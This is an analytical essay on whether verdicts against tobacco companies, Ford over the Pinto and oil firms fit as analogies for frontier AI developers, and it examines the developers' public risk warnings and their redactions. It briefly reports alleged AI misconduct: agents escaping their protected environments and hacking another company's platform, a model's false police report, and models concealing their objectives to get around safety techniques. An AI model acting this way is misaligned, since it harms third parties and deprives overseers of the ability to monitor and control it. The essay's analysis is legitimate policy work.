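# Where corporate hazard precedents fail as analogies for frontier AI developers

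## How past corporate verdicts are applied to AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX do this in the United States, as do Alibaba, DeepSeek and others in China. They train a model by running a learning program on vast amounts of text, images and other data, which takes large data centers and a lot of money. The finished model can write, program, converse and help with research, and other businesses build products on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, reported that the computing power used for training was growing about fourfold a year. Developers now also sell their models as agents, which carry out a series of steps for a user rather than only answering questions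 as an ordinary chatbot does.

The two fears about this work that matter most here are misuse and loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, defines misuse as deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The system may work exactly as its makers intended. Loss of control means that a system acts harmfully without a human directing it. It can result from what Grey and Segerie call misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not want. They call a risk catastrophic when it would strike roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential.

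Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Bommasani and colleagues noted that in mid-2025 some thought AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. These are personal estimates, with no record of past cases to check them against.

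Smaller losses of control have already happened. Four advocacy groups sued five developers in November 2026. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that hundreds of agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. They also list an AI model's false report to the Philadelphia police and an intrusion into an Australian government healthcare database. None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe in Grey and Segerie's sense.

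### Tobacco, the Pinto and oil as precedents

According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the plaintiffs in that lawsuit argue that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable", and they rely on the companies' own warnings about their technology. *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (CBS News, 2026) describes the accusation as "knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity". A few months earlier, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) had applied the tobacco comparison to a different group of cases, the lawsuits over chatbots, such as Florida's against OpenAI.

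Grey and Segerie make the comparison more systematically, grouping three precedents under the heading of "indifference": cigarettes, the Ford Pinto (a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could burn in a rear-end collision) and OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. In all three, they find that the company started with good intentions, learned clearly that its product did harm, and decided to carry on. They are more tentative about AI, writing that competitive pressure "might" lead developers to discover a safety risk and release the system anyway. The precedents support this reasonably well as a forecast of how companies behave under pressure, but they can't show that a particular developer has already done it.

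The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) goes further in *We've been here before!* and argues that AI companies are already misleading the public "knowingly", as many companies did before them. Guest also draws a parallel with tobacco companies, which bought influence over science. Philip Morris, for example, ran a ten-year public relations campaign that promoted "sound science" to cast doubt on evidence about environmental toxins. AI companies now fund researchers and institutes, which gives academics conflicting interests. But industry money can bias research without anyone lying, so evidence about funding does not settle whether AI companies are deceiving the public.

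Critics of the AI industry disagree about whether it has repeated the tobacco industry's central misconduct. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with the same cigarette executives but describes AI companies as doing nearly the opposite, advertising future dangers to draw attention away from present ones.

Bommasani and colleagues use the precedents more cautiously. They discuss tobacco companies, which privately confirmed the dangers of smoking while publicly disputing them, and oil companies, which did much the same with their own climate research. They conclude from the tobacco case that developers should disclose what they know about risks, and from the oil case that outsiders should verify what companies report. But they say explicitly that they are not suggesting AI developers share those industries' motives. Many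 American AI companies, they note, have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, which set danger thresholds and promise specific precautions once a model crosses them, though it remains to be seen whether the companies will live up to those declarations.

This disclaimer barely weakens their argument. They want to know what regulators should do when a company knows more about a hazard than anyone else and profits from the product, and that situation calls for outside checks whether the company's managers are cynical or sincere. Anyone who wants to condemn a developer as people condemned the tobacco companies has to show much more than superior knowledge and a profit motive.

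### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments, which compare a source, the case we already understand, with a target, the case we want to understand.

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

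At best, the premises of an argument by analogy lend some support to its conclusion, without making it certain. Here the source is a company such as a cigarette maker, the target is a frontier AI developer, and the further feature inferred about the target is that it acted wrongly, as the source did.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments of this kind in two columns, one for each case. The accepted similarities between the columns form the positive analogy and the accepted differences form the negative analogy. What we know about the source but not yet about the target makes up the neutral analogy. (The terms go back to John Maynard Keynes.) A rough version for tobacco and AI might look like this:

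| | Cigarette maker | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Profits from a product that it knows to be dangerous | Profits from a product that it believes may become very dangerous |
| Negative analogy | Denied the danger in public | Warns of the danger in public |
| Neutral analogy | Had internal research more damning than its public statements | Outsiders mostly cannot tell |
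| Conclusion at issue | Acted wrongly | Acts wrongly? |

Lawsuits eventually forced the tobacco companies to open their files. Until something similar happens to AI developers, critics who assume the developers' files are just as bad and defenders who assume they are clean are both guessing.

Hesse also required that there be no essential difference between the source and the target, so an analogy fails once we learn that the target lacks properties that were essential in the source. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with fluid flow. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, and on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved. It is hard to say what "essential" means, because whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion we want to draw. A box differs from a rectangle in something as basic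 as its number of dimensions, but someone who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter can sensibly guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

The philosopher Paul Bartha, in his book-length theory of analogy, builds this dependence into two conditions. Prior association requires a clear connection within the source between the similarities and the conclusion. Potential for generalization requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, so there must be no critical disanalogy. To apply these conditions, one first explains why the conclusion holds in the source. In the rectangle example, that explanation is a proof. One then lists what the proof relied on and checks whether any of it is missing from the target.

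Hesse wanted the connection within the source of an analogy to be causal, which suits physics. A verdict on a company instead connects facts to blame through moral reasons, and Bartha's conditions can be extended to cover this. The list of reasons people condemned the company then takes the place of the proof.

In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The court argued that the manufacturer owed "reasonable care" because carelessness could foreseeably injure the consumer, who had no chance to examine the product beforehand. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The same reasons applied, even though a lift is not much like a bottle of ginger beer. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because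 one of the reasons for the original judgment was missing: he had had the opportunity to examine the crane and even knew about its defects.

### What studies of AI analogies have found

Research on analogies in AI policy has mostly examined other comparisons, but two of its findings also apply to corporate precedents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of that comparison can point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that depends on tangible fissile material and was led by governments, whereas AI is intangible software with uses throughout the economy and is led by private companies. Hatz argues that these differences do not by themselves make the comparison useless, because writers often use it for purposes that do not require a close similarity. They use it to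 find vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, to learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy after 1945, and to make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

Hatz contrasts all three purposes with transferring a policy directly from one domain to another, which requires close similarity. Applying a moral judgment about one company to another is surely more like transferring a policy. The companies must be closely alike in the respects that justified the judgment, but they can differ in other ways.

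Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, identify a common weakness in these comparisons. Writing about generative AI's effect on culture and knowledge, they criticize "gestalt analogies", which convey that something momentous is happening without specifying which property of the older technology is being compared. Someone who calls AI a new printing press might mean that it spreads text widely, undermines established authorities or changes culture quickly, and each meaning implies a different lesson. "Big Tobacco" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to deceiving customers, funding favorable research, addicting young people or killing people on a large scale, and evidence that AI developers do one of these is seldom evidence that they do the others.

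Qadri and colleagues also distinguish between consequences that follow from a technology's mechanism and those that depend on choices still open to designers and institutions. This matters for blame because we can ask why a company didn't remove a danger it could have designed out, but if the danger comes with the technology, the question is whether the company should have built it at all. In a section on the "analogy trap", *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI systems as actors whose effects we can't fully trace to any single person, which would make it harder to say who is to blame for what.

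### Recklessness, negligence and the grounds of a verdict

The precedents involve two kinds of fault, recklessness and negligence. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when an engineer realizes that a fuel tank may rupture and approves it for no good reason. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, whether or not one saw the risk. The ginger beer manufacturer could be negligent without knowing about the snail, and an engineer who never thought of the danger is negligent if he failed to run a crash test that any competent colleague would have run.

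Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so whether conduct is reckless depends largely on whether the risk was justified. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation consciously takes a substantial risk with a patient's life, but this isn't reckless if the patient has agreed and would probably die without it. Frontier AI developers have acknowledged some risks on the record. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". A company that has written this would struggle to claim it was unaware of the possibility, so the remaining dispute is whether the risk is as large as critics believe and whether anything justifies taking it.

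People who condemn a company for endangering the public usually rely on some mixture of seven facts about the case. Each can be a ground of the verdict, meaning a fact that made the company's conduct wrong.

- Knowledge: the company knew about the danger, or had evidence that it could not reasonably ignore.
- Deception: it hid or denied what it knew, so that customers and officials made their decisions on false information.
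- Harm done: people were in fact injured or killed.
- Trivial benefit: what the product gave the public was small beside the danger.
- An available fix: a safer design or a substitute existed at a bearable cost.
- Lack of consent: the people in danger had not agreed to it, or had no practical way to refuse.
- Causal responsibility: the company's own conduct brought the harm about, or made it noticeably worse.

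Of these grounds, knowledge distinguishes recklessness from negligence. The size of the benefit, the existence of a fix and consent all bear on whether the risk was justifiable. Harm and causal responsibility connect the company to a result. Deception is somewhat separate, because lying to customers about a product's safety would be wrong even if the product turned out to be harmless.

Few verdicts depend on all seven, and some would hold without one or two of them. If the cigarette makers had been candid from the start, the case against them would be weaker, but they would still have sold an addictive product that killed a great many of its users.

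### Testing a difference

A disanalogy is a difference between a precedent and the AI case. It affects the verdict only if it removes or strengthens one of the grounds for it.

The ginger beer manufacturer was held liable because the drinker could not inspect the bottle. That reason did not apply in the crane case, because the workman could inspect the crane and did. OpenAI's statement about superintelligence has a similar but more limited effect. A cigarette maker that denied the link with cancer deceived its customers about whether the danger existed. A developer that announces the danger does not deceive anyone on that point, so a critic who still wants to accuse it of deception has to find something else it misrepresented, such as the quality of its safeguards.

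A difference in motive matters less than it seems to. A defender of AI developers might cite the disclaimer in the California report and argue that these companies, unlike the tobacco industry, sincerely want their technology to benefit humanity. Even if that is true, the companies in all three of Grey and Segerie's precedents also began, by Grey and Segerie's own account, with decent aims: an enjoyable product, an affordable car, and pain relief. People blame those companies for continuing after they understood the danger, and good motives don't weaken that ground for blame. Motives may still affect how harshly we judge the people involved. Good ones may also make a company more likely to stop when it should, but that should be checked against its behavior.

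Bommasani and colleagues observe that seat belts and tobacco rules let individuals substantially reduce their own risk, whereas people "cannot meaningfully 'opt out'" of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely. A smoker could at least try to quit, but someone who has never used a chatbot would still share in the consequences of an engineered pandemic or a failed power grid. This difference makes the AI case worse, because it strengthens the objection that people have not consented to the risk.

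A difference between two cases can strengthen an argument by analogy, as an example from science shows. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But cold hinders life, so the ancient planet was probably the better place for it.

This is why a long list of differences proves nothing by itself. Cigarettes are made of leaves and sold by the pack, while AI models are made of numbers and sold by subscription, and the tobacco industry is centuries older. Such a list could run for pages without touching any of the seven grounds. There is also no natural way to count differences, since "AI has many uses" becomes a dozen differences if we list medicine, teaching, programming and so on separately. Long lists of similarities are no better. The philosopher Peter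 Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", said of swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments, and nobody would infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one color do.

Adding up the differences from past cases also fails because a single difference can weaken one ground for a verdict and strengthen another. A developer that openly warns of catastrophe is harder to accuse of deceiving the public, but its warnings are strong evidence that it knew of the danger.

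## Admitting the danger instead of denying it

### Why a court ruled against the cigarette companies

Studies in 1950 found that people with lung cancer were much more likely than others to be heavy smokers. In December 1953, the researcher Ernst Wynder and two colleagues reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumors when painted on mice. That month, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Kayser-Bril, they feared that the government would curb smoking and decided to ask for more evidence rather than dispute the findings directly.

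On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said that they believed their products did not injure health, that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that they considered people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to pay for research into the question.

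Some tobacco company employees were less doubtful about the dangers of smoking than their employers. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the medical literature early in 1953 and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

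The US Department of Justice sued the tobacco industry in 1999 under RICO, a law written to fight organized crime. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had schemed to defraud the public for about half a century, beginning with the Plaza meeting. She found that they had lied about addiction, their control of nicotine levels, the diseases smoking causes, "light" cigarettes, secondhand smoke and their marketing to teenagers. She also found that they had suppressed research and documents. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

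Kessler's ruling was about fraud. Selling cigarettes was legal before the ruling and still is. Although she wrote bluntly about how many people cigarettes kill, she held the companies liable because they had lied to their customers.

Liggett, a smaller cigarette maker and one of the defendants, broke with the rest of the industry in the 1990s. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it cooperated with the states suing the other companies. Kessler imposed no remedies on Liggett because she saw no reasonable likelihood that it would commit fraud again. But Liggett went on selling cigarettes that were just as deadly, so anyone who thinks it is wrong to sell a lethal, addictive product for profit had almost as much reason to condemn the company after its admission as before.

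### What AI leaders say about the danger

The people who run AI companies have been warning about their technology for longer than most of those companies have existed. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk had given similar warnings the year before. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Between those two events, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

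In November 2025, Amodei told *60 Minutes* that AI companies could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew about dangers, didn't talk about them and certainly didn't prevent them. AI companies that do talk about the dangers could still fail to prevent them.

Amodei went much further in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he names loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as serious risks and says that the industry must slow down. He argues that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer because AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked another company's systems, and he worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access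 much like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone.

Anthropic told investors much the same in October 2026 in its S-1, the document an American company must file before first selling shares to the public. It warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that it may therefore become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The company also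 conceded that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures, as *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes. A cigarette maker is unlikely to have told investors anything like this in 1954.

The length of the list is weaker evidence of candor than it looks. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves, since shareholders find it much harder to sue over a danger that the prospectus described. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both reactions seem fair, since the filing is alarming for a Wall Street document but mild compared with Amodei's essay.

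### What an admission proves

Kessler's ruling against the tobacco companies was mostly about deception, and a developer that warns of catastrophe has not deceived the public about whether the danger exists. But its candor makes it easier to convict of recklessness, because the hard part is usually proving what a company was aware of. It took decades of lawsuits, leaks and court orders to bring out the tobacco companies' internal memos, while Anthropic acknowledges the danger in a prospectus that anyone can read.

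A company's admission of danger is evidence that it knew of the danger, but the admission doesn't make its conduct more reckless. A company that knew just as much and denied the danger would be at least as reckless. Critics sometimes blur this distinction. If people treat a public warning as an aggravating fact, lawyers could advise the next company not to put its concerns in writing.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report saying that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it so long as "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport argues that if AI companies truly believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else too. If they don't believe them, he argues, they are frightening millions of people for money, and he calls either possibility monstrous.

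The Ford example works because we already know that Ford should recall trucks that catch fire. Most of what AI leaders fear, though, comes from models that nobody has built yet. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to Anthropic's private data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and it agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. In a closer analogy, Ford would sell reasonably safe trucks today and spend the proceeds on an engine that Ford itself says might burn down cities in 2029. That is still alarming, but we would object to the engine program, and the safety of this year's trucks would not answer the objection.

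Newport's first alternative also leaves out the possibility that a company believes its warnings but thinks that stopping alone would make things worse, which is roughly Amodei's position. Whether that reasoning holds up depends on what one company's restraint would achieve in a race. Either way, a sincere warning does not by itself prove that the company must stop, because recklessness requires a risk that is unjustifiable as well as known.

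General warnings also do not by themselves show the awareness that recklessness requires. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but that estimate covers AI as a whole. Someone who accepts it can still believe, rightly or wrongly, that his own company adds little to the danger or even reduces it. The S-1 is somewhat stronger evidence of awareness, since parts of it concern Anthropic's own models and their behavior.

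Amodei writes in his essay that not building AI has serious costs, "while building it too fast is reckless", and then argues that the industry must now slow down. This goes beyond admitting that a danger exists and comes close to admitting that the present pace, to which Anthropic contributes, is wrong. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that the company will bring in the evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless its competitors do too. Amodei can reply that the limits he wants only work if others accept them. But he can no longer reply that he did not see the problem, so his defense rests entirely on justification.

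### When a warning excuses the company that gives it

A warning often reduces blame. A shop that puts a sign beside a wet floor has done most of what we ask of it, because customers can then walk around the puddle. The sign shifts the job of avoiding the hazard from the shop to the customers, so it works only if they read it in time, understand it and have somewhere else to walk.

Cigarettes show the limits of a warning as a defense. American packs have carried a health warning since 1966, and the companies later used it in court to argue that smokers had chosen the risk. That argument was reasonable for an adult who started smoking in 1990 knowing what the label meant. It was much weaker for someone who became addicted at fifteen, particularly while the industry was denying that nicotine was addictive, and it didn't apply to children breathing a parent's smoke, because they had no choice.

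The S-1 warning works well for the investors it addresses. Brian Mulberry, an investment strategist whom Ortutay interviewed, praised the disclosure rules because they let people decide whether to "participate by offering their hard-earned money". Anyone frightened by the prospectus can invest elsewhere. Nobody can opt out of the catastrophe in the same way, even by not buying the product.

They might still act together. Voters can demand rules, legislators can pass them, and employees can refuse to do the work or leave. Insurers sometimes discipline a dangerous industry by refusing to cover it, although Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophic AI incident. So if a public warning excuses anything, it does so by helping governments act while there is time.

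This is why lobbying matters so much to the defense. A company that warns the public and then works to prevent the public from responding has disclosed the danger while making it harder to avoid. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, even as Altman was calling for regulation around the world. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the advocacy group Public Citizen accused the companies more generally of warning about AI-driven cyberattacks after having blocked regulation.

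Anthropic's record is more mixed. Amodei says the company has long argued for well-considered regulation, even when accused of wanting to shut out rivals. But a bill it had drafted leaked in the fall of 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) judges the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. The bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing.

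Opposing a particular bill does not make a company a hypocrite, because some bills are bad and sincerely worried people disagree about them. A company would undermine its warnings if it supported regulation in general but found fault with each proposal that would burden it at all. Establishing such a pattern would require checking the company's positions bill by bill, and the answer could easily differ between OpenAI and Anthropic.

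### Are the warnings sincere?

Many critics don't accept that the companies mean what they say. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's existential risks in January 2026. To an investor, a warning that AI is the most consequential technology in history sounds like a reason to invest. The article adds that Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, were too modest for someone who really thought civilization might be destabilized within a year or two.

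The timing shows very little, because Anthropic raises money often, Amodei writes often, and companies seldom arrange $30 billion in seventeen days. The point about remedies is better, since what people do about a danger is a good guide to how seriously they take it. But that point became weaker in September, when Amodei began asking for the whole industry to slow down.

Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings were meant to distract. Before 2023, European and American officials who discussed AI risks meant documented problems such as discrimination. In March 2023, with the AI Act under negotiation, Musk and others signed a call for a moratorium, but none of the executives who signed it observed one. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed for themselves. Kayser-Bril also observes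 that even the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophic risk, always played down its own. This is decent evidence that the warnings were useful to the companies, but it doesn't show whether they were true, because a true warning can distract as well as a false one.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander offers more direct evidence about sincerity. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people full-time, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, turned to activism the same year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, though one might expect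 him to talk of doom if it were such good advertising.

Alexander's other main argument is that Amodei can't have invented his fears to sell shares in 2026, because he already had them in 2013. In October of that year, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a conversation about the risk from superintelligence that runs to 62 pages in transcript. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worrying in public about an arms race in which companies neglect safety.

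David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the same point in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, recorded by openparliament.ca. He called the idea that extinction warnings are a publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because these concerns go back decades. He said chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. He thinks they are frightened of what they are building, want someone to defuse the race, and wrongly believe that no one can, but also want to make "tons of money".

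Krueger's explanation, a mixture of motives, seems to me the most believable, but an impression isn't enough to support that judgment, so it helps to ask what each theory explains.

The 2013 conversation shows that Amodei's fear is older than his company, which the marketing theory cannot explain. But people can hold a belief for years and then discover that it helps sell a product, so the transcript is little evidence of why a company chooses a particular week or tone for its warnings.

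Critics also can't consistently use the same warning to accuse a developer both of faking alarm and of recklessly ignoring a danger it believes in. If the warning is only marketing, the company does not believe in the danger, so the warning can't prove that it knowingly took a terrible risk. Krueger's account avoids this problem because someone who believes the risk is 10% but talks as though it were 30% is exaggerating but still aware of a very large risk.

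### Open about the danger, less open about the details

A company can mislead people about a danger without denying it, by admitting the danger in general but withholding the facts outsiders would need to judge how close it is. The best-documented example so far concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company whose models help build their successors could outpace its own safety work, so Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for that kind of acceleration.

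Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

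Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its November review, METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. An earlier METR review, from May (METR, 2026), had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

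This is a small offense compared with the Frank Statement. "Not yet twice as fast" was Anthropic's honest best guess, and the company gave METR the document that revealed the gap. In a post on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing alarming things it could have kept to itself. But the public version left out the doubt where it mattered, and readers could not have noticed. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

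Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge. The company supplied internal metrics, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although Brinsa notes that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, telling METR that these confidential details could help competitors speed up.

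The risk of speeding up AI research is a better reason for withholding details than the tobacco companies had. They hid research because it would have hurt sales and lost them lawsuits, and telling smokers about cancer would not have made cigarettes any deadlier. Publishing a recipe for faster AI research might well make AI more dangerous, but the recipe is also worth a great deal of money. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged both that the details were commercially sensitive and that they could show other labs how to go faster. Both reasons favor the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each one influenced the decision.

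METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether it mattered to the conclusions. The cigarette companies' critics had no comparable right, and often did not know that the research existed. Anthropic also does not redact everything it can. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) records that the company could have vetoed or cut that review but made no redactions. Even so, the public must take METR's word for the most important evidence about acceleration. The danger of helping rivals is a reason to withhold that evidence from the public, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from a government, because regulators with a duty of confidentiality could read it without passing it on to competitors.

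Employees are another source of specific facts, and companies can make it expensive for them to talk. Alexander recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI was warning the world about AI at the time. It dropped the practice after the press reported it.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. In his announcement thread, he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. AP's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that, if anything, the reverse was true. He said many executives and senior researchers choose their words to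 sound sensible in the press, but he had heard the same people express fear in private.

If Coxon is right, AI insiders are more worried than they say in public, as tobacco insiders were. The gap between private belief and public statement is far smaller than it was in tobacco, because AI companies do warn of catastrophe, even if they word the warning cautiously. The marketing theory predicts a gap in the other direction, since a company that hyped the danger would sound more frightened in public than its staff were in private.

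One former employee's account of private conversations is thin evidence, but his colleagues did not dispute its substance. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". By contrast, Brown & Williamson sued its former research chief, Jeffrey Wigand, when he spoke out in the 1990s.

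A legislature can take testimony under oath about a developer's private fears and redacted metrics. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), praises Anthropic for giving METR access and backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report. The tobacco files came out only after decades of illness and litigation. A subpoena now would reach Anthropic's files before the catastrophe the company warns about, while lawmakers could still act on what they learned.

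## Hindsight and luck in verdicts on past companies

People judged the companies in the usual comparisons after the deaths, which is not yet true of AI developers. Knowing the outcome can make a company's earlier choices look more foolish, or more wicked, than they were. If this happened with the famous precedents, critics are judging AI developers by verdicts partly shaped by hindsight. The Ford Pinto is a good case to check because later writers have examined the evidence against Ford in detail.

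### The Pinto scandal

Ford put the Pinto into production in August 1970 to compete with the Volkswagen Beetle. *Pinto Madness* (1977), an article in Mother Jones, made the car notorious. According to the magazine, Ford planned the car in 25 months instead of the usual 43, so it was already making the factory tools when crash tests showed that the fuel tank was weak. The tank sat behind the rear axle. If another car hit a Pinto from behind at more than about 30 miles per hour, bolts near the axle could tear the tank open, and a spark could then start a fire. Ford ran eleven crash tests before production, and only three of the cars kept their tanks intact. All three had modifications that Ford left out of the cars it sold, including a plastic baffle that cost a dollar.

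Mother Jones estimated that at least 500 people, and perhaps 900, had burned to death in Pinto crashes that would not otherwise have seriously injured them. It explained Ford's inaction with an internal memo in which the company weighed an $11 improvement against 180 deaths a year, valued at $200,000 each, and found the improvement too expensive. Most people know this version of the story, in which Ford calculated that paying for the deaths would cost less than fixing the car.

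The best-known Pinto lawsuit, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, arose from a 1972 collision on a California freeway. The driver died, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. On top of compensation, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. The trial judge cut the sum to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981.

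### What Ford calculated

The memo is real, but Ford prepared it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was considering a new standard, rather than to decide what to do about the Pinto. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that it dealt with fires after rollovers, whereas people feared the Pinto because of rear-end collisions. The figures covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by all manufacturers. Ford sent the memo to NHTSA at least two years after Pinto production began, so it can't explain why the company built the car as it did.

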